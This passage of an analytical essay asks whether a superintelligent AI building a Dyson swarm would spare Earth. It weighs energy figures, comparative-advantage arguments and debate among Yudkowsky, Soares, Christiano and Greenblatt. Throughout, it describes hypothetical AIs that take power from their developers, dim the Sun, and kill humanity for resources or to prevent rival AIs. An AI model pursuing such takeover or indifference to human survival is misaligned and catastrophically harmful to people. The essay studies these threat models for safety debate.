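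Lloyd's formula allows one kilogram of matter about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, thousands of times more than the Landauer limit allows a complete Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance. But reaching that speed would mean turning the kilogram's whole mass into energy that takes part in the computation, and the result would resemble extremely hot plasma more than any machine. Correcting errors would also create heat that the computer had to shed. No known design comes close to this speed, so the limit is probably a poor guide to what a real AI would want.

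Taylor predicts that within 10,000 years something will have turned at least half of the Sun's mass and energy into machines, fuel and supporting equipment, and calls this estimate conservative. The energy required makes it look far from conservative. Based on Wright's energy figure for the whole Sun, removing half its mass would take more than ten million years of present solar output. In 10,000 years, the full output could remove only about 100 Earth masses, or 0.03 percent of the Sun.

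Fusion could supply the difference, since a kilogram of hydrogen releases about 3,000 times the energy needed to lift it off the Sun. But finishing in 10,000 years would require more than a thousand times the Sun's present output, and if 1 percent of that became heat, the solar system would have to shed more than ten times as much heat as it does today. Earth would probably become far too hot for life, even if nobody took any of its rock.

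*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) describes a slower, less extreme form of star lifting, in which a civilisation would accelerate particles at the Sun's surface until they escaped its gravity. With less mass pressing on the core, the Sun would fuse its hydrogen more slowly and last longer. The paper's simulation removes 5 × 10^19 kilograms a year, about 5 percent of the mass of Ceres, using less than a thousandth of the Sun's output. Taylor's pace would be two million times as fast.

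The simulated project is meant to keep Earth habitable as the Sun ages and brightens. *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) likewise models a form of star lifting that holds the light reaching a planet constant while the star loses mass. Star lifting therefore doesn't have to reduce Earth's sunlight, but it does when the builder aims to get matter or save fuel.

Removing half of the Sun's mass would dim it so much that leaving a gap in the swarm to let sunlight through would not help Earth. Under a common rule for stars, brightness is proportional to mass to the power 3.5, so a Sun of half the mass would eventually shine about an eleventh as brightly. Its weaker gravity would also let Earth drift out to twice its present distance. Together, these changes would leave Earth with about 2 percent of its natural sunlight. Even removing 1 percent of the Sun's mass would do serious damage,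 because it would eventually cut Earth's sunlight by 5 or 6 percent, close to the loss that froze the planet in the most sensitive climate model.

An AI might dim the Sun even if it had no use for the matter. SC2_Alexandros (2025) argues, in a post that LessWrong marked as falling just short of its standard for new users, that an AI planning for billions of years would see sunlight as wasted fuel and reduce the Sun to between 1 and 10 percent of its present brightness. SC2_Alexandros expects this even from an AI told to keep humanity alive as long as possible, and argues that the dimming would freeze the biosphere, so the AI would have to move people or replace them. That last step is weak, because an AI with such a goal could light Earth artificially with less than a millionth of the power of a Sun dimmed to 1 percent.

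## What sparing Earth would cost, and whether a low cost protects it

A builder that spared Earth would give up the sunlight that falls on it and the matter in it. It might also have to expand more slowly to keep the planet habitable, and it could lose far more from that delay than from giving up the sunlight. These losses would look smaller to a builder that expects to own billions of galaxies than to one that expects to own a single star and its planets.

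### Sunlight and matter

A builder who left a gap in the swarm for Earth would lose little more than the sunlight Earth receives, 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, if collectors beyond Earth caught the light that missed it. Keeping people alive without their planet would take even less. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so the whole population needs about 800 billion watts, or two parts in 10^15 of the Sun's output. Crops store only about 1 percent of the light they receive, so feeding everyone from crops grown under lamps might take 100 times as much power, which is still only about 1/2,000 of the sunlight Earth receives.

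Sparing Earth's matter can require a much larger sacrifice than sparing its sunlight. A builder that wanted as much memory as possible and could use only the rocky planets would lose half its capacity by sparing Earth. If it could also use the Sun's gas, it would lose about three millionths of it.

A builder that can reach other galaxies would give up almost none of its resources by sparing Earth's sunlight and matter. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion bright galaxies. Their star counts imply that those galaxies contain about 1.2 × 10^21 stars. If each star were as bright as the Sun, the sunlight that reaches Earth would be about 4 × 10^-31 of their combined light.

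### What a year's delay costs

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and it carries distant galaxies away from us. Nothing launched today, even at the speed of light, can reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. That distance shrinks over time, so a builder that starts later can reach fewer galaxies.

Armstrong and Sandberg give no yearly loss, but one follows from their distances. They calculate that a probe launched now at 99 percent of light speed could reach galaxies that are at present up to 13.3 billion light-years away. A light signal sent a year later would reach about one light-year less far, measured in today's distances. If the probe's range shrinks by the same amount, the share of the reachable volume lost is three times the share of the radius lost:

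share lost per year ≈ 3 × 1 / (13.3 × 10^9) ≈ 2.2 × 10^-10

A fuller calculation with their equations gives about 1.9 × 10^-10, or one part in five billion. Probes launched at 50 or 80 percent of light speed lose nearly the same share, because their range is shorter but shrinks more slowly. For the fastest probes, a year's delay means losing a little less than one bright galaxy.

By coincidence, a builder that stayed in the Solar System would lose about the same share by waiting a year. The Sun should shine for roughly another five billion years, so that delay would waste one part in five billion of its remaining light.

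| What the builder gives up | Share of the Solar System's supply | Share of the reachable galaxies' supply |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 4 × 10^-31 |
| Earth's matter | half of the rocky planets, or 3 millionths if the Sun counts | 2.5 × 10^-27 |
| One month | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-11 |
| One year | 2 × 10^-10 | 2 × 10^-10 |

A builder that stays in the solar system loses as much by permanently leaving Earth its sunlight as it would from a delay of about 2.3 years. If the builder wants to expand to other galaxies, the loss is equivalent to a delay of less than a tenth of a trillionth of a second.

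### Six hours to reach every galaxy

Time matters so much to this second kind of builder because the launch needs little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate what it would take to send self-copying machines to every galaxy within reach. Each machine weighs 30 grams and travels with a rocket that slows it down on arrival. It lands on an asteroid or planet and builds more machines from the material there.

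Their probes carry no launch fuel because fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, accelerate them with power from a Dyson swarm. For the calculation, they keep the one-third efficiency of their Mercury plan and assume that the launchers waste half of the power. At 99 percent of light speed, hitting a speck of dust could destroy a probe, so they send 40 to each galaxy, compared with two at the lower speeds.

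| Braking rocket | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies | Launch time, 30-gram machine | Launch time, 500-tonne machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

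The launch masses in the table are for the 30-gram machine. The 500-tonne version comes from a cautious 1980 design, and Armstrong and Sandberg treat it as an upper limit. Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram factory that can start an industry on a bare asteroid, so the launch time could be anywhere from minutes to thousands of years.

Leaving Earth its sunlight would lengthen the six-hour launch by about 10 microseconds and the 11,400-year launch by less than three minutes. The builder wouldn't need a complete swarm, since with 1 percent of the Sun's output the six-hour launch would take 25 days. An AI trying to reach distant galaxies quickly could therefore launch its probes while Earth still had nearly all its light. The danger to Earth at that stage would come from how fast the AI built its industry.

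### How long protecting Earth would take

Two researchers who think an AI might spare people have guessed how long keeping Earth livable would delay it. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), an essay by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He also considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), puts the delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year.

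Neither derives the figure, but a simple formula shows what it depends on. To keep Earth habitable, the builder has to move its growth into space before waste heat becomes dangerous. Suppose this leaves it with 1/k of the equipment it would otherwise have had, and that its industry doubles in time T wherever it is. It then falls behind by:

delay ≈ T × log₂ k

With a hundredth of the equipment, the builder falls 6.6 doublings behind. If its industry doubles every month, the delay is about six and a half months and the builder loses 10^-10 of the reachable galaxies. If it doubles every year, the delay is 6.6 years and the loss is 1.3 × 10^-9. Greenblatt's estimate of a one-month delay requires either very fast growth or only a small shortfall in equipment. His estimate that preserving Earth would probably mean giving up less than a billionth of all resources is safer, since it holds for delays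 of up to about five years.

### Yudkowsky's sunlight argument

Yudkowsky's 2024 post for MIRI answers the claim that the Solar System is too large for superintelligent AIs to need Earth, a view he attributes to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. His reply comes down to three premises:

1. Leaving a gap for Earth costs a swarm's builder a tiny share of its income, but more than nothing.
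2. A builder that cares about nothing on Earth will not pay even a tiny amount to keep Earth lit.
3. The size of the Solar System neither makes the cost zero nor makes the builder care.

It follows that a builder that wants all the Sun's light and doesn't care about Earth will leave no gap.

He illustrates the second premise with Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77.18 out of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send someone that amount, but nobody can count on receiving it just because he is rich.

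Critics replied that Arnault gives large sums to charity. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault may do good, but says the comparison is only about paying for a particular goal that the payer doesn't share. Even if Arnault gave out $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend money on.

Others find the comparison unfair because people would be asking to keep something they already have. One reader suggested imagining instead that Arnault has taken over a small company, and its founder asks him for a pension of $77 a year to avoid starving. Many owners would agree out of sympathy or a sense of fairness, but an AI with either of those would not be indifferent.

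The argument is valid, and physics supports the first premise for a swarm inside Earth's orbit. A collector in the gap would capture as much energy as any other, and if the gap were closed, collectors would not have to steer around it. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI that did care about people would not need a large Solar System to keep them alive, because the 800 billion watts they need is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

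### Why trade would not guarantee survival

Perhaps people could pay for their sunlight. Economists have known since the nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The gains come from comparative advantage, which depends on what each country gives up to make one more unit of a good.

In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, making 30 hot dogs and 30 buns takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries get the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

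The example assumes that Sylvania's people and land stay as they are. Suppose instead that Freedonia could replace the Sylvanians with machines as productive as its own workers. In the 45 hours that the Sylvanians worked, the machines could make 75 hot dogs for Freedonia. Through trade, Freedonia got only 15 and had to give buns in exchange. So although Freedonia is better off trading than not trading, it might gain even more by taking Sylvania's land.

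Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. Yudkowsky's example is horses, which people sent to glue factories once cars made them unprofitable to feed. Earth's sunlight is about 21 million watts for each person alive. To earn it, people would have to make goods that an AI valued more than anything it could make with the same power, and sell them for less than any other supplier. That seems very unlikely if machines can do every job better and more cheaply.

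A better economic objection is that taking things by force also uses resources and carries risks. The United States could conquer Costa Rica but has little to gain by it. AIs that grow rich under existing law and depend on courts and contracts to deal with one another might respect human property too, because breaking the rules for one group would make every owner less secure. Critics answer that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone with almost no effort or risk, or that the AIs could agree to exclude humans, who would consume a lot and produce almost nothing. The objection is reasonable for a world of many AIs with similar power, but it depends on the strength of their institutions rather than the size of the Solar System.

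### Whether some AI would want all the light

An AI with modest goals might have no use for the last half-billionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky argues that at least one AI would want it, even if others didn't, just as some people, like Elon Musk, keep working after earning a million dollars though many others stop. If OpenAI stopped at an easygoing AI, Meta or another company would build a more ambitious one.

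He also compares such an AI to the chess program Stockfish, which has no passion for chess but defends every pawn because keeping its pawns usually helps it win. He thinks a version that gave pawns away once it was sure to win would be no simpler to build.

However, the developers of another program, which plays the board game Hex, found that it took longer than necessary to finish games it was certain to win, and that it was hard to train this out without making it play worse. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, often gave away points late in a game and won by the smallest possible margin. Developers had rewarded both programs for winning, not for speed or margin of victory. An AI that could fully satisfy its goals with one percent of the Sun's light might likewise leave the rest alone.

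Earth would be safe only if every AI able to build a swarm were contented in this way, or if the contented ones restrained the others. Greenblatt makes the same point about industrial growth, arguing that if several AIs hold power and some want to expand fast, expansion will happen unless the others make a deal with them or fight them. He adds that an AI with no wish to expand could still kill people as a side effect of its other actions.

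### Soares on Earth's resources

Soares applies the same reasoning to everything on Earth. He argues that an AI can take the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's, so the greater resources of the Sun and asteroids don't give it a reason to leave Earth alone. His test is whether the AI would gain more from a resource than it would use up in taking it. The energy in living things is too small to matter for long to a large industry, but the test applies equally to Earth's sunlight and rock.

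Soares's essay also gives a reason for killing people that has nothing to do with resources. People who have built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill everyone than to watch them all indefinitely. The researcher Carl Shulman disputes this in the comments. He estimates that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little compared with the food and energy that people need to live, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. If his estimate is right, the risk of a rival AI is a strong reason to kill everyone only until the AI has enough resources to guard them easily.

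Soares also answers the objection that people are far more powerful than cows and have not wiped them out. He says people keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into anything more useful. The horse population collapsed after the car arrived, and most remaining horses are kept because people like them. He concludes that an AI that liked having people around would not kill them, but that nobody knows how to build such an AI.

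### The case for slight concern

Christiano and Greenblatt dispute how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent to people, though they don't dispute that an AI with all the power, no concern for people and no outside reason to keep them alive would let them die. Christiano puts the gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. He argues that even a very weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh so small a gain.

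He thinks such preferences are common. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping strangers and honouring gods they don't believe in. Training shapes an AI's preferences in messy ways, and he thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. Shulman agrees with nearly all of this and adds that an AI might keep people for trade or science.

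Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he expects this concern to lead to a replacement for humanity rather than its survival. The argument continued in his *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He says there that he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on fish that grew wiser and learned the meaning of friendship. Another participant likes chickens and wishes them well, but would not mind a future without any.

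Christiano replies that this is not how most people help others. If the creatures hate the plan, people try something else, and if nothing works they can leave the creatures alone. By concern he means respect for what existing weak beings want for themselves, not a preference for beings of a certain kind. His opponents doubt that such respect would survive once an AI had thought hard about its values and gained the power to act on them. One of them expects that even Christiano would end up giving no special weight to those who happened to be alive in 2022.

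In the same exchange, Wei Dai suggests that if training can leave an AI with a one-in-a-trillion wish to protect the weak, it could also leave a one-in-a-trillion wish to watch its enemies suffer or to hold power over others. He says he might prefer death to whatever this mixture of wishes produced. Christiano accepts that an AI might want things for people that they would hate, and says he is arguing only against the idea that it wouldn't care what happens to them. His argument is therefore a reason to think survival is more likely, but it doesn't show that people would welcome the result.

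A somewhat generous AI would also have many possible beneficiaries. One critic of the slight-concern view imagines people begging a future AI for Earth, and the AI answering that its many earlier versions would then each want an Earth too. The best reply is that people would already exist when the AI took over, so it would have to do something with them, whereas it could ignore beings that nobody had created yet. Training data is also full of humans, so an AI is more likely to have preferences about them than about most things, though Wei Dai's point shows that those preferences could be bad for humans.

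### Caring a little and caring enough

Whether slight concern is enough to save Earth depends on how the AI weighs that concern against its other goals. Christiano and Greenblatt assume that the AI would set aside a small share of whatever it owned. A critic disagrees, using the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. If the prices are the same and the shopper never tires of peaches, the shopper spends the whole budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1 percent for apples.

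Greenblatt answers that he means a willingness to give up a billionth of all resources, which is stronger than liking Earth a little. He thinks people have this willingness. Even those who want to do the most good overall would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

Either kind of concern can be enough for an AI to leave Earth its sunlight, but they differ greatly in how much delay they would justify. An AI that values every reachable star equally, however many it already has, would give up less than a billionth of one star by sparing Earth's sunlight, but about 230 billion stars by delaying a year. If it valued a living Earth as much as one star, it would leave a gap in the swarm for the sunlight, but it would wait only about 0.14 milliseconds to keep Earth habitable.

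A reader's reply to Greenblatt's notes shows how easily people underestimate this. The reader suggests that an AI might slow its expansion to save everyone if it lost one unit of value for each person killed and gained 1,000 for each star it used. Eight billion lives would then be worth eight million stars, which by the figures above would justify a delay of only about 18 minutes.

An AI that set aside a fixed share of its resources would treat Earth better. If it gave up a billionth of the reachable galaxies, it could accept a delay of about five years, but a trillionth would allow less than two days. With only a trillionth set aside, people might survive only in some form that uses fewer resources. Greenblatt suggests that an AI with very little concern for people could boil the oceans while keeping them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as computer programs. He estimates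 that keeping people only as programs would take around a trillionth of all resources, perhaps less.

He also lists circumstances in which slight concern fails altogether:

- The AI is impatient. If it valued everything 1 percent less for each year of waiting, a month's delay would cost it about 0.08 percent of all it hoped for, some 50 million times the loss from cosmic expansion.
- Several AIs are racing and can't agree to slow down together. One that paused to protect people could lose a large part of its share to the others. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects a single AI to win too quickly for a long struggle over resources.
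- The AI never gets round to it. Human organisations rarely carry out tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work, though Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at it.

### Payment or judgement from others

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive because others cared about them. It could expect to meet alien civilisations one day, and some of them might trade for living humans or distrust an AI that had killed its makers. Greenblatt and Christiano also take seriously forms of bargaining that need no contact, in which each side works out what the other would do and acts on that. Christiano gives the example of people who survive elsewhere and simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, then reward the ones that treat their humans kindly. A real AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might spare people in case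 it was.

The most general version of this idea is that a civilisation should cooperate with distant strangers who reason as it does. Soares considers this mumbo-jumbo. He agrees that aliens might buy humans, but points out that an AI could scan people's brains, kill them and sell the recordings. Aliens that wanted people alive would also have to care about humans in particular, because they could instead fund any number of happy beings of other kinds. As for reputation, people would have no way to punish a powerful AI, so other powers might learn little from its treatment of people about how it would treat an equal.

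The only evidence for these ideas is the reasoning itself. They would help Earth more than slight concern does if an outsider offered a lot, because one with many galaxies could make up for what an AI lost by waiting. If the AI wanted as many galaxies as possible, the outsider would have to offer it the equivalent of nearly one galaxy for each year it waited.

### How likely people think survival is

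Greenblatt gives rough odds for a scenario in which AIs that defy their developers seize nearly all power. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own concern or from outside payment. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at 20 percent, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is about 70 percent. After allowing for AIs with stronger motives and for those that don't want to expand fast, he estimates a 15 percent chance that industrial expansion kills every human.

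The takeover itself could also kill people, as could an AI that actively wanted them dead. Including those dangers raises Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction to about 25 percent, with around half of all people now alive expected to die. Christiano had earlier put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. One reader accepts the structure of Greenblatt's argument but puts the chance that the AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent, compared with Greenblatt's 85 percent.

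These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He considers the notes relevant to the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares responded that weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, and that most ways of selling people to aliens would involve something most people would call death. Greenblatt and Soares agree that humanity would lose control of its future in a takeover even if everyone survived.
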